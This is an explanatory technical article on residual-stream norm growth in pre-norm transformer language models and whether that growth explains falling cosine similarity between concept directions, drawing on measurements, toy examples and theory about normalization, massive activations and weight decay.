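# Residual-stream norm growth and the cosine similarity of concept directions in transformer language models

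## The residual stream, concept directions and the question about their similarity

A transformer language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, turns each piece of text into a vector, or list of numbers, and revises it layer by layer before predicting the next piece. These vectors tend to get longer from the early layers to the late ones, which is called residual-stream norm growth. Researchers also find directions in the same vector space that correspond to concepts such as sentiment or negation. In some models, the directions for different concepts become less alike in later layers. Because both trends occur across the same layers, the growth in length might be causing the fall in similarity. Alternatively, the model might be separating its concepts more in later layers.

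### How a pre-norm transformer builds its residual stream

The model splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a starting vector for each one, called the embedding. It then applies a stack of layers, each with an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each token separately. Each part computes an update vector and adds it to a running total for the token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues called this running total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). It is the sum of the embedding and every earlier update, and it has hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. Each update stays in the sum unless a later one cancels it.

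Let x(l) be one token's residual stream at step l. In the pre-norm design, which most current language models use, the next step is

x(l+1) = x(l) + f(Norm(x(l)))

where f is an attention part or an MLP and Norm is a normalization layer, which rescales a vector to a standard size. (An attention part also takes in the normalized vectors of earlier tokens, which the formula leaves out.) Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write each layer as two such steps, with the MLP starting from the stream that attention has already changed. After the last layer the model normalizes once more and multiplies the result by an output matrix, which gives a score for every possible next token.

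Two kinds of normalization layer are in common use:

LayerNorm(x) = g ⊙ (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + b

RMSNorm(x) = g ⊙ x / RMS(x)

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the vector's coordinates, and RMS(x) is the square root of the mean of the squared coordinates. The gain g and the shift b are learned vectors, ⊙ is coordinate-wise multiplication, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed RMSNorm as a substitute for LayerNorm that takes less computation. The two are equal when the coordinates average to zero. Llama, Mistral and Qwen models use RMSNorm, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

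With every gain set to 1 and no shift, RMSNorm divides the vector (1, 3, 5, 7) by its RMS, √21 or about 4.58, and returns (0.22, 0.65, 1.09, 1.53). This result has length 2, and in d dimensions the length is always √d before the gain is applied. With the same settings, LayerNorm first subtracts the mean, 4, and returns (−1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34). The vector (10, 30, 50, 70) gives the same two results because both formulas divide out the overall size.

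In a pre-norm model, each layer reads a normalized copy of the residual stream, so it has no access to the stream's length. Its update is added to the stream x(l) itself, which nothing rescales. Figliolia and Millidge (2026) point out in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* that an update that would turn a short stream sharply therefore barely turns a long one. For example, a perpendicular update of length 1 turns a stream of length 1 by 45 degrees, but turns a stream of length 10 by less than 6 degrees.

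The original transformer of 2017 had a different arrangement, now known as post-norm, with the normalization applied to the stream:

x(l+1) = Norm(x(l) + f(x(l)))

Post-norm returns the stored vector to a standard size after every step, but it also makes training harder. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) proves that post-norm models start out with large gradients near the output, which is why they need a "warm-up" period of small learning rates. Pre-norm models trained well without a warm-up. Some newer models normalize each part's output as well as its input, so that x(l+1) = x(l) + Norm(f(Norm(x(l)))). Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) named this arrangement Peri-LN and counted the open models Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 as examples. Normalizing the output limits the size of each update, but the sum of the updates can still grow.

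*Attention Residuals* (2026), a report by the Kimi team at Moonshot AI, makes a more radical change. It calls pre-norm the dominant paradigm but replaces its plain sum with a weighted average of earlier outputs, using learned weights that add up to 1. The team trained a 48-billion-parameter model this way, and its outputs stayed bounded across depth. Findings about length in pre-norm models may therefore not apply to every new architecture.

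### Concept directions and cosine similarity

To find a direction for a concept, researchers usually run the model on two sets of texts, one with the concept and one without it. They record the residual stream at a chosen layer and token, average each set, and subtract:

v = (mean activation with the concept) − (mean activation without it)

This is the difference of means, which Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) also scale to length 1 in *HARC*. In *The Concept Allocation Zone*, Henry (2026) computed such directions at every layer for seven concepts, including credibility, causation and negation, using 250 contrasting pairs of texts per concept. The method relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the assumption that the model encodes a concept as movement along a line. A difference of means can be computed for any two sets of texts, whether or not that assumption holds for the concept.

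Suppose a toy model has three-dimensional activations. Two texts with the concept give (5, 6, 1) and (7, 6, 3), and two texts without it give (2, 3, 1) and (4, 1, 3). The means are (6, 6, 2) and (3, 2, 2), and the concept direction is their difference, (3, 4, 0). The third coordinate varies between texts but has the same mean in both sets, so the difference is zero there.

Cosine similarity measures how nearly two vectors point the same way:

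cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their norms, so stretching either vector doesn't change it. The value is 1 for vectors with the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. If a second concept in the toy model has the direction (0, 3, 4), its dot product with (3, 4, 0) is 12, both norms are 5, and the cosine is 12/25, or 0.48. All of that similarity comes from the middle coordinate, the only one in which both vectors are nonzero, and the two directions would be perpendicular without it.

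The cosine similarity between concept directions varies widely in actual models. *From Stories to Features* (2026) covers 1,036 concept vectors. At layer 22 of Qwen3-8B, the vector for warmth versus coldness has a cosine of 0.943 with empathy versus indifference, and 0.850 with care versus harm. The warmth–coldness vector's median cosine with the other 1,035 vectors is 0.163.

Whether a cosine of 0.163 is large depends on the typical cosine between two random directions, which is small in high dimensions. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) derives its size by treating one of two random unit vectors as an axis, so that the cosine is the other vector's coordinate along that axis. The squared coordinates of a unit vector add up to 1, and no coordinate is special, so each square has an expected value of 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions.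 The cosine's typical size is therefore 1/√d. For d = 4096, the width of Qwen3-8B and many other models of its size, that is 1/64, or about 0.016. Two random directions in such a model almost always lie within a few degrees of a right angle.

The cosine between two random directions has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√d. Its average absolute value is about a fifth smaller than that standard deviation, or 0.012 at this width. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) uses two standard deviations as its threshold for similarity above chance, which would be 0.031 here. A cosine of 0.163 is more than five times that threshold.

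The floor is probably too low for real activations, though. The derivation assumes that vectors are equally likely to point in any direction, but Henry notes that a few dimensions account for much of the variance in real residual streams. If concept directions effectively varied over only 100 dimensions, unrelated ones would have cosines of around 0.1. A cosine that falls from 0.3 to 0.1 over the layers might then have reached chance level, or it might still be six times chance level.

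### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

A plot of cosine similarity against depth can show different things, depending on which vectors are compared. Here, the vectors are the directions for two different concepts at the same layer. When their cosine similarity falls toward zero with depth, the directions become closer to perpendicular, which is called orthogonalisation.

Other studies compare a single concept's direction at different layers and often find low cosines. Henry compared the direction at a shallow layer where the concept stood out with the direction at a deep one and found average cosines of 0.12 to 0.41, depending on the concept, though only a few models contributed for some concepts. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) reports a mean cosine of 0.285 between a concept's directions at the start and end of the stretch of layers in which it forms.

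The directions of different concepts can change between layers without moving apart. Suppose the toy model shifts every coordinate one place to the right between two layers, so that (3, 4, 0) becomes (0, 3, 4) and (0, 3, 4) becomes (4, 0, 3). Each concept now has a cosine of only 0.48 with its own earlier direction, but the cosine between the two concepts is still 0.48. The first concept's late direction is the same as the second concept's early direction.

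*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) reports on steering directions in four models of 28 to 34 layers. With one exception, the absolute cosine between versions of the same direction at different layers falls from about 0.5 when the layers are two apart to near the random floor when they are eight apart. However, the same groups of directions are similar to each other within every layer. The directions rotate together across layers, so comparing them within one layer cancels the rotation. Averaging each direction over many layers before taking the cosine destroys this pattern of similarity, because the average mixes nearly perpendicular vectors.

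Some published cosines compare vectors for different concepts taken from different layers. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compares vectors for different cues, each taken from the layer where it worked best, on the grounds that an additive residual stream gives all layers a common space. In Gemma-3 12B, three of the four vectors had cosines of 0.49 to 0.82 with one another, although they came from layers as far apart as 12 and 41. High values like these are informative, but the fourth vector's lack of alignment with the others is harder to interpret. It could reflect a difference between the cues or just the rotation that other studies find between distant layers.

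The cosine between two raw activations, computed without subtracting means, can also be confused with the cosine between concept directions. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) reports that the average cosine between the final-token activations of different prompts is about 0.2 in Llama and Mistral models and about 0.8 in a Pythia model, and hardly changes across layers. These values depend heavily on what all the activations have in common. In the toy model, adding 100 to the first coordinate of every activation raises the cosine between the two class means above 0.999 but leaves their difference at (3, 4, 0). The similarity among raw activations can therefore be high or rising while concept directions move apart.

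### Two readings of a falling cosine

When the cosine similarity between two concept directions at the same layer falls with depth, the model may have reorganized its representations. Early layers would represent related concepts with a shared direction, such as one for negative text in general, and later layers would split it into separate directions that the rest of the network can use independently. Chua and colleagues similarly interpret the late-layer fall they found between harmfulness and refusal, and they use it to help choose which layers to fine-tune.

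The other reading is that the fall is a by-product of growing norms. On this reading, layers keep adding material to the residual stream for many purposes, the vectors get longer, and the measured directions become less similar without the model having refined anything. Lengthening a vector without changing its direction leaves its cosines unchanged, so something that accompanies the growth would have to cause the fall. For instance, the updates might add a different component to each concept direction, or the larger activations might vary more from text to text and make the averages noisier.

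The choice matters to anyone who uses these directions on a working model. A monitor typically takes the dot product of an activation with a concept direction and raises an alarm when the result passes a threshold. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the residual stream to strengthen a concept, or subtracts one to weaken it. With directions of length 1, pushing the stream 10 units along one concept changes the monitor's score for a second concept by 10 times their cosine. That is 4.8 units at a cosine of 0.48, and about 0.16 at the random floor for 4,096 dimensions. This arithmetic holds at that layer regardless of why the cosine is low.

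The cause of the fall in cosine similarity affects which layer to use and how far to trust the directions found there. If the model has separated the two concepts, a late layer is a good place to monitor one without setting off alarms for the other, or to steer one without changing the other. If noise in the averages caused the fall, the late directions are poorer estimates of both concepts, and a monitor built on them would miss cases that one built on an earlier layer would catch. If the late layers have only added unrelated material to each direction, the low cosine is real but may have no bearing on how the model uses either concept, so steering along one direction could still change behavior that depends on the other concept.

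## Measurements of norm growth in released models

If norm growth lowers the similarity between concept directions, the size of the effect should depend on how much the residual stream grows and in which layers. Stefan Heimersheim and Alex Turner measured this growth in GPT-2 and several other model families in 2023, and later researchers measured it in newer models. The norm grows in nearly all of these models, but the amount depends heavily on the model, the layers and the tokens.

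### Heimersheim and Turner's study

Turner ran dozens of prompts through GPT2-XL, a 48-layer model from OpenAI, and plotted the norm of every token's residual stream at each layer. The norm grew exponentially from layer 5 to layer 41, by about 4.5% per layer, which multiplies it by 1.045³⁶, or about 4.9, over those 36 layers. Heimersheim had earlier seen similar growth in GPT-2 small.

The two researchers then made the same plot for other models, including the OPT, GPT-Neo and Pythia families. Exponential growth appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and most of the models' plots had long straight stretches. In GPT-2 small and DistilGPT2, the smallest models, the norm grew faster than exponentially, so its percentage growth rose with depth.

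In some of EleutherAI's Pythia models, the norm of the residual stream fell in the last two layers. This surprised Heimersheim and Turner, because a layer cannot read the stream's norm and so should have trouble writing an update of the right size to cancel part of the stream. They suggested that a model may learn to predict the norm well enough to do this anyway.

In GPT2-XL, the first token was a start-of-text marker. Its norm rose sharply in the first layers and then followed a different curve from those of other tokens, so Heimersheim and Turner left it out of their averages. Because a token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, the first token's residual stream is the same whatever text follows. Its norm is therefore easy to predict, and later layers could cancel parts of the stream more reliably than they could for other tokens.

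Heimersheim and Turner also looked for the cause of the growth. Later layers might have larger weights and so write larger updates regardless of their input. Alternatively, something in the residual stream might cause the larger updates. For example, two normalized vectors have the same length, but one might contain more features and activate more of an MLP's neurons, which would produce a larger update.

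To compare these explanations, they examined the weights and gave the MLPs random vectors, normalized in the same way at every layer. Any growth in the outputs would then have to come from the layers. The results mostly favored the weights:

- **Attention:** Each of the 25 attention heads in a layer has a matrix that determines what it writes when it attends to a token. The norms of these matrices grew with depth at about the same rate as the actual attention updates.
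- **MLPs:** From layer 30 to layer 43, the outputs for random vectors grew at the same rate as the outputs for real text.

However, the random vectors imitated real activations poorly, producing attention outputs about five times too large and activating about four times as many MLP neurons as real text did. When Heimersheim and Turner measured the MLP weight matrices separately, none grew at the expected rate, but the share of active neurons did rise exponentially from about layer 5 to layer 20, even for random inputs. Their software had also merged each normalization layer's gain into the weights that follow it, so some of the measured weight growth may be growth in the gains.

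Heimersheim and Turner favored the explanation that old features are easier to overshadow than to delete, though they offered it as a guess and did not test it directly. To delete a feature, a layer has to write its exact opposite at the right length. Writing each new feature 4.5% larger than the last layer's, so that the old ones fade in comparison, is simpler. Over 36 layers, a feature that no later layer renewed would fall to about a fifth of its original share of the stream's length. There are also formal explanations based on how updates accumulate.

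New material turns a concept direction only if that material differs, on average, between texts with and without the concept, so this kind of fading would not by itself separate two concept directions.

### Growth in newer models

*Intrinsic Structure* (Dhor and Chen, 2026) measured norm growth in three models on Wikipedia text. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) measured it in three other models, at five sampled layers in each. It left out the final layers because the last token's activation there is expected to point mostly toward the answer's output direction.

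| Model | Source | Layers covered | Total growth | Growth per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | Heimersheim and Turner | 5 to 41 of 48 | about 4.9× | 1.045× |
| GPT-2 small | Dhor and Chen | analysed range, of 12 | 4.3× | 1.111× |
| Gemma-2-2B | Dhor and Chen | analysed range, of 26 | 1.5× | 1.077× |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Dhor and Chen | analysed range, of 36 | 4.4× | 1.326× |
| GPT-J | *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* | five, excluding the last layers | 3.1× | – |
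| Pythia | *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* | five, excluding the last layers | 3.7× | – |
| Llama | *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* | five, excluding the last layers | 8.8× | – |

Dhor and Chen's total and per-layer growth figures cannot both apply to the same layers. At a factor of 1.326 per layer, the norm in Qwen3-8B-Base would reach its 4.4-fold total in just over five layers and grow more than 25,000-fold over all 36. At its own per-layer rate, GPT-2 small would need almost 14 layers to reach its total, but it has only 12. The per-layer figures make more sense as local rates than as averages over the whole model.

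Dhor and Chen also fitted a linear model of how activations change from one layer to the next, with the logarithm of the norm as one of its inputs. The fastest-growing component of this model grew by a factor of 1.137 per layer in GPT-2 small, 1.107 in Gemma-2-2B and 1.291 in Qwen3-8B-Base. All three are within 3% of the measured rates, so the growth is regular enough for a simple model to recover it.

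Only the ratio of the norm at one layer to the norm at another is comparable between models. Multiplying a pre-norm model's embeddings and all its updates by ten would leave its predictions unchanged, because every layer normalizes the stream before reading it. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* found that the norms in GPT-J and Pythia were 4.8 to 20.1 times those in Llama at the sampled layers, although Llama's grew the most.

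Gemma-2-2B had the smallest total growth, which fits its design because it normalizes each update before adding it to the stream. This is weak evidence that the design limits growth, however, because the models also differ in size, training and the layers covered. The differences in growth could be used to test whether norm growth is the main cause of orthogonalisation. If it is, concept directions should separate much more in a model whose stream grows nearly ninefold than in one whose stream grows by half.

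### The size and direction of updates in Llama 3.1 70B

Growth in the stream's norm is the combined effect of many updates, some of which may strengthen what is already in the stream while others remove it. Csordás and colleagues measured the size of the updates in Llama 3.1 70B, using ten grade-school math problems. The stream grew rapidly with depth, while the updates grew more slowly overall. Relative to the stream, the updates stayed about the same size through the first half of the model, then became much smaller around the middle, with the sharpest drop in attention. Their relative size rose again only in the last few layers.

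They also calculated the cosine similarity between each update and the stream it is added to. The cosine is positive when the update points partly along the stream and strengthens what is there, and negative when it points partly against the stream and removes some of what is there. It is zero when the update is perpendicular to the stream, as it would be if the layer were writing a new feature unrelated to the existing ones.

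The cosine also affects how much an update lengthens the stream:

‖x + u‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖u‖² + 2 ‖x‖ ‖u‖ cos(x, u)

Suppose the stream has length 10 and the update has length 3. If the cosine between them is 0.2, the new stream has length 11. If the cosine is zero, the length is about 10.4, and if it is −0.2, the length is about 9.8. The stream gets shorter only when the cosine is below −0.15, so an update with a cosine between −0.15 and zero removes part of the stream's existing content but still makes the stream longer.

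In Llama 3.1 70B, the cosine was close to zero in the first layer, where the model seems to gather context from neighboring tokens. It was mostly positive in the next few layers and mostly negative through the rest of the first half. It turned positive again around the middle, where the updates also became relatively smaller. The large changes made by early layers therefore often remove existing content, while later layers tend to reinforce it with smaller changes.

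The updates in GPT2-XL must also have pointed partly along the stream. Growth of 4.5% per layer requires an update about 30% as long as the stream if the update is perpendicular to it, but only 4.5% as long if it points in exactly the same direction. Heimersheim and Turner found that the updates were much too small to produce the growth if uncorrelated with the stream, and more than large enough if perfectly aligned with it.

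Reinforcement in late layers is some evidence against the idea that those layers only add unrelated material. But an update with a positive cosine can still add a lot of new material. At a cosine of 0.1, 99% of the update's squared length is perpendicular to the stream. Csordás and colleagues also caution that a layer may strengthen one feature and write another in the same update, and the cosine would not reveal the new feature. Models probably also store many features in overlapping directions, so a cosine of zero only approximately indicates a new feature.

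### Massive activations and average norms

A few very large coordinates can determine most of a vector's length. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) named these coordinates "massive activations" and found them in fixed dimensions, mostly at particular tokens. A coordinate counts as massive if its absolute value is greater than 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median absolute value in its layer. If 4,096 coordinates all have size 1, the vector has a norm of 64. Changing one of them to 1,000 raises the norm to about 1,002.

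In LLaMA2-13B, the massive activations occur only at the first token, in coordinates 2100 and 4743. LLaMA2-7B also has them at the first period or line break, and some other models have them at words with little meaning of their own, such as "and" or "of". *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traced the massive activations to one MLP layer. A single coordinate of that layer's input, whose position is fixed for each model, controls whether the layer's output contains them.

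Massive activations appear to act as constants. According to *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025), setting them to zero severely damages a model's performance, but replacing them with their average over many inputs does little harm. A head's attention weights must add up to 1 even when no token is useful to it, and in that case the weight usually goes to a token with massive activations.

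*Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) reports the first token's norm at several layers of Llama-3.2-3B. The norm is 1.13 at the embedding and about 594 by layer 5. It barely changes through layer 20, then falls to 248 at layer 27, the last. These values were identical for eight different prompts, as expected for a token that cannot attend to any other. In the middle of the model, the first token's norm is about 14 times that of a typical later token. This jump and plateau differ sharply from the steady exponential growth that Heimersheim and Turner found at other tokens.

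*The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) compared the residual-stream norm at the first position with the norm at the other positions in 16 models. The ratio peaked at 310 in Llama-3.1-8B and 203 in Mistral-7B, both at layer 2. It peaked at 10 to 42 in the Pythia models, 3 to 6 in Qwen3.5 and less than 3 in OLMo-2. The Llama and Mistral ratios probably peak so early because the norms at the other positions are still small at layer 2.

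When the first token's norm is 310 times that of the other tokens, it can badly distort an average. Suppose the first token in a 128-token passage has a norm of 310 and the others have a norm of 1, so the average is 3.4. If the other tokens' norms then grow tenfold while the first stays the same, the average rises to 12.3, an increase of only 3.6-fold. Leaving out the first token or reporting the median avoids most of this problem.

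The same distortion can affect other comparisons between layers. Gahtan and colleagues measured how distinct a model's averaged activations are from layer to layer, relative to a reference case with unrelated updates of equal size. Fifteen of the 16 models scored below the reference, but Gemma-3-12B scored 17% above it because of a few long vectors. When the researchers scaled each token's activation to length 1 before averaging, Gemma-3-12B's score fell to 34% below the reference, in line with the others.

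A first token's large norm does not always come from one extreme coordinate. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, removed the largest coordinate from such a token in a 51-million-parameter model, and the token's norm changed by only about 5% because many other large coordinates contributed to it. In fully trained Pythia models, by contrast, a few coordinates were much larger than the rest. Their positions vary with the random seed. Three versions of Pythia-410M trained from different seeds had none of their top three coordinates in common. Researchers who remove fixed coordinates therefore have to identify them separately for each model.

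### Variation between tokens and prompts within a layer

Norms also vary within a single layer, which affects how much each text contributes to a difference of means. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) measured this variation in seven models at three quarters of their depth, using the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean).

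For the last token of each prompt, the coefficient was 6% to 9% in the Llama and Qwen models but 53% in Gemma-2-9B. Aparin and Gaintseva attribute the difference to Gemma's additional normalization layers. The coefficient also varied across ten collections of text, from 17% on questions about medical research to 88% on scientific papers in Gemma, and from 5% to 13% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

Across all prompt tokens pooled together, the coefficient of variation rose to between 100% and 479%. First tokens with very large norms can explain values this high. For example, if one token has 100 times the norm of 127 others with equal norms, the coefficient is about 490%. For tokens the models generated, the coefficient was 11% to 21% in the six instruction-tuned models and 90% in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B.

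Similar prompts produce even more uniform norms. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, used 40 similar prompts in seven models and averaged over layers. The standard deviation was 2% to 4% of the mean, including in two Gemma models. The wide variation in Gemma-2-9B may therefore depend on the mix of texts as well as the architecture.

These differences matter because a plain average gives longer activations more weight. With a coefficient of 8%, an activation one standard deviation above the mean length is about 1.2 times as long as one a standard deviation below. With a coefficient of 53%, the ratio is more than three. Unequal lengths are therefore a minor concern for concept directions taken from the last token in these Llama and Qwen models, but in Gemma a few long activations could pull a concept direction toward themselves.

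### The length of the stream and the geometry of concept directions

All of these measurements describe the residual stream as a whole, while a concept direction is only the average difference in the stream between two sets of texts. The stream's norm and this difference can each change without affecting the other.

For example, suppose texts with neither of two concepts have a mean activation of (100, 0, 0), texts with the first have a mean of (100, 3, 4), and texts with the second have a mean of (100, 4, 3). Subtracting the first mean from the other two gives concept directions of (0, 3, 4) and (0, 4, 3), which have a cosine similarity of 0.96. As in the earlier toy model, increasing the first coordinate of every activation by the same amount would lengthen the means without changing either direction.

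Now suppose that the first coordinate stays at 100 but a later layer changes the two concept averages to (100, 5, 0) and (100, 0, 5). Their norms do not change, but the concept directions become (0, 5, 0) and (0, 0, 5), and the cosine between them falls from 0.96 to zero.

Massive activations can act like the first coordinate in this example. As Guda notes, they may dominate the norm but contribute little to the variation between inputs, because they hardly change. They cancel if both sets of texts have them at the token where researchers record the activations. If the model has massive activations at periods and only one set of texts ends in periods, the massive activations will dominate the measured concept direction.

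The same growth in the stream's norm with depth can therefore occur with almost any pattern of cosine similarity between concept directions. To connect the two, researchers need to measure the norm of the difference of means at every layer, and its cosine similarity with the directions for other concepts.

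## Why norms grow, in theory and in training experiments

The norm of the residual stream depends on the lengths of the updates and the angles between them. Researchers have worked out how different kinds of update make the norm grow, and have trained models whose streams grow less or more than usual. These models allow a fairly direct test of whether growth makes concept directions less similar.

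### Three patterns of growth

When a layer adds an update f to a stream x, the squared norm changes by 2 x·f + ‖f‖², so the stream gets longer unless the update points far enough against it. Figliolia and Millidge argue that updates are unlikely to do so layer after layer in a high-dimensional space, where unrelated vectors are nearly perpendicular. If x and f are unrelated, x·f is close to zero and the squared norm rises by about ‖f‖². The stream can therefore grow even if growth doesn't help the model.

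Suppose the stream starts with norm 1 and each layer adds an update of length 1, perpendicular to everything before it. The squared norm then rises by 1 per layer, so the norm after l layers is √(1 + l), or about 5.7 after 32 layers. Franke, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2025), in *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformers*, derive the same square-root growth for independent random updates, whose dot products average to zero.

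If the updates have length 1 but point in the same direction as the stream, the norm rises by 1 per layer and reaches 33. A cosine of only 0.1 between each update and the stream raises the final norm to 8.0, compared with 5.7 for orthogonal updates. Figliolia and Millidge expect nearly linear growth early in training, when the layers' outputs still point in about the same direction as the embedding.

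The norm grows exponentially if each update is a fixed fraction of the stream's current norm. If each update is 10% of that norm and points in the same direction as the stream, the norm grows by a factor of 1.1 per layer, or about 21 over 32 layers. If each update is 30% of the norm but perpendicular to the stream, the factor is only √1.09 per layer, or about 1.044, which is close to the rate in GPT2-XL.

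| Updates | Norm after l layers | 8 layers | 16 layers | 32 layers | Cosine between first and last stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length 1, perpendicular | √(1 + l) | 3.0 | 4.1 | 5.7 | 0.17 |
| Length 1, aligned | 1 + l | 9 | 17 | 33 | 1 |
| 30% of the stream, perpendicular | 1.044ˡ | 1.4 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 0.25 |
| 10% of the stream, aligned | 1.1ˡ | 2.1 | 4.6 | 21 | 1 |

In these examples, aligned updates produce the most growth without changing the stream's direction. Perpendicular updates produce much less growth but leave the stream nearly at right angles to where it started. The amount of growth is therefore a poor guide to how much the contents of the stream have changed.

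Exponential growth requires later layers to write longer updates than earlier ones. Franke and colleagues suggest a reason. After L perpendicular updates of length 1, the stream has a length of about √L, so a new layer needs an update of similar length to overwrite it. If every layer wrote a perpendicular update as long as the whole stream, the norm would grow by a factor of √2 per layer, or about 65,000-fold over 32 layers. Norms in released models grow far more slowly, so most layers must make smaller changes than that.

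### Normalized inputs, gains and weight decay

Normalization fixes the length of a pre-norm layer's input. The length of its output can vary, up to a limit set by the layer's weights and gains. If the same limit M holds at every layer, the stream's norm after L updates is at most its starting value plus M × L, so it grows at most linearly. Exponential growth can therefore continue through a deep model only if the limit rises with depth. Over a shorter stretch of layers, the norm could also grow exponentially under a constant limit if later layers produced outputs closer to that limit, for instance by activating more of their neurons.

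Weight decay works against a rising limit because it shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step, so a weight stays large only if training keeps restoring it. Figliolia and Millidge argue that this discourages late layers from writing updates with large enough norms to keep pace with the growing residual stream.

Developers often exempt gains from weight decay, so a model can still increase its layers' outputs through them. Franke and colleagues think the gains, rather than the weights, probably produce the larger outputs of late layers. In *LayerRoPE*, Srivastava and Kanan (2026) examined the gains of 16 released models. In LLaMA-2 7B, the gains before the MLPs rise almost steadily with depth, and about 99% of the coordinates follow one shared curve. These gains also change with depth in most of the other models, though not clearly in Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 or Gemma 7B. The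 gains before attention generally show no clear change with depth.

Srivastava and Kanan also trained a pre-norm model with 1.3 billion parameters and no weight decay. The last layer's gains grew to about twice the first layer's, so weight decay is not needed for gains to grow with depth.

*Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (Kan, Li and colleagues, 2025) treats training as a control problem in which each layer steers the residual stream toward a good final output. It proves that without weight decay, the best solutions for a pre-norm model include arbitrarily large updates, because the training objective does not penalize their size. With weight decay, it proves an upper bound on the average size of the final activations that is proportional to (1 + C)ᴰ, where D is the number of layers and C depends on the strength of the decay. For Peri-LN models, which normalize each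 layer's output as well as its input, the bound grows only linearly with D. Actual growth can be slower than these bounds allow. If every layer's update in a pre-norm model stays below a fixed limit M, the norm grows at most linearly with depth, which in a deep enough model is well below the exponential bound.

In *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026) varied the strength of weight decay in models with 1.2 billion parameters. They tracked the variance across the coordinates of the last layer's activation vectors. When the coordinates average about zero, this variance is proportional to the squared norm, so the norm doubles when the variance quadruples.

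The variance fell steadily as weight decay increased, but perplexity, a measure of prediction error where lower is better, did not. It fell from 15.63 without weight decay to 14.83 at a setting of 0.1, then rose to 15.55 at 1 and 773 at 3, where the model had collapsed. Weight decay therefore controls growth but also changes what the model can learn, so comparing these models would not isolate the effect of the norm.

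Other design choices had similar effects on the variance. Models in which all the attention heads in a layer shared one set of keys and values had about half the variance of models with separate sets. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their MLP weights for each token, had about a sixth to a third of the variance of ordinary models with the same number of active parameters. Differences in norm growth between model families therefore have several causes.

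### The curse of depth

In 2025, Wenfang Sun and colleagues coined the term "curse of depth" for the weak contribution of late layers in pre-norm models, which they attributed to the growing variance of the residual stream. Their argument concerns each layer's Jacobian, the matrix that describes how a small change in the layer's input changes its output.

When the residual stream has a large norm, a small change to it barely changes its direction, and so barely changes the normalized copy that the layer reads. The layer's response to a small change therefore weakens as the norm grows, unless the layer's weights and gains grow too. The residual connection still passes the change along in full. When the norm is large enough, the layer's output thus changes by almost exactly as much as its input, and the Jacobian approaches the identity matrix.

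Muhtar and colleagues restate the theorem behind this argument. It assumes that the inputs, intermediate vectors and weights are independent and Gaussian with mean zero, and that the variance of the stream grows exponentially with depth. Under these conditions, the layers' combined effect on a small change stays below a fixed bound, however many layers the model has. Suppose, for example, that the first layer amplifies a change by a factor of 1.5, the next by 1.25 and the next by 1.125, with the excess over 1 halving each time. The product never exceeds 2.4, and the later layers add almost nothing.

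The theorem assumes exponential growth, so it cannot explain why norms grow. Its independence assumption also fits trained models poorly, since their updates depend on what is already in the stream. Growth weakens late layers only if their updates don't grow in proportion to the stream. If each update is 30% of the stream's length, for example, the norm grows exponentially while the last layer changes the stream's direction as much as the first. Csordás and colleagues found that the updates in Llama 3.1 70B become much smaller relative to the stream around the middle of the model, which is closer to what the theorem describes.

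To test the argument, Muhtar and colleagues trained models of equal width with 12, 16, 24 and 32 layers. The deeper models had a higher variance at the last layer and Jacobians closer to the identity. The researchers then replaced each layer in turn with its best linear approximation, and called the layer effective if this raised the loss by more than 10%. All 12 layers were effective in the shallowest model, but only 18 of 32 were in the deepest. The paper's summary scores for these models, 0.75 and 0.53, also fall with depth but do not match the counts. The 32-layer model still had the lowest perplexity, 13.47 against 13.72 for the 12-layer model, and it had about two and a half times as many parameters.

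The claim that late layers do little because the norm is large is hard to reconcile with the idea that norm growth causes orthogonalisation. A concept direction is an average difference between activations, and a layer's Jacobian describes what the layer does to small differences. If the Jacobian is close to the identity, the layer leaves concept directions and the cosine similarities between them almost unchanged. Strong norm growth would then tend to preserve the cosines in late layers rather than lower them. Attention could still change them by bringing in differences from earlier tokens, and the differences between two sets of texts may be too large for the Jacobian to describe well.

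### How similar the layers would be with unrelated updates

Because updates accumulate, neighboring layers resemble each other even when each adds something new. Gahtan and colleagues calculated how much resemblance accumulation alone would produce. They compared layers using centered kernel alignment (CKA), a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly two layers arrange the same inputs, regardless of rotation or overall scale. Their measure of effective depth is equivalent to 1 divided by the average CKA over all pairs of layers, including each layer paired with itself.

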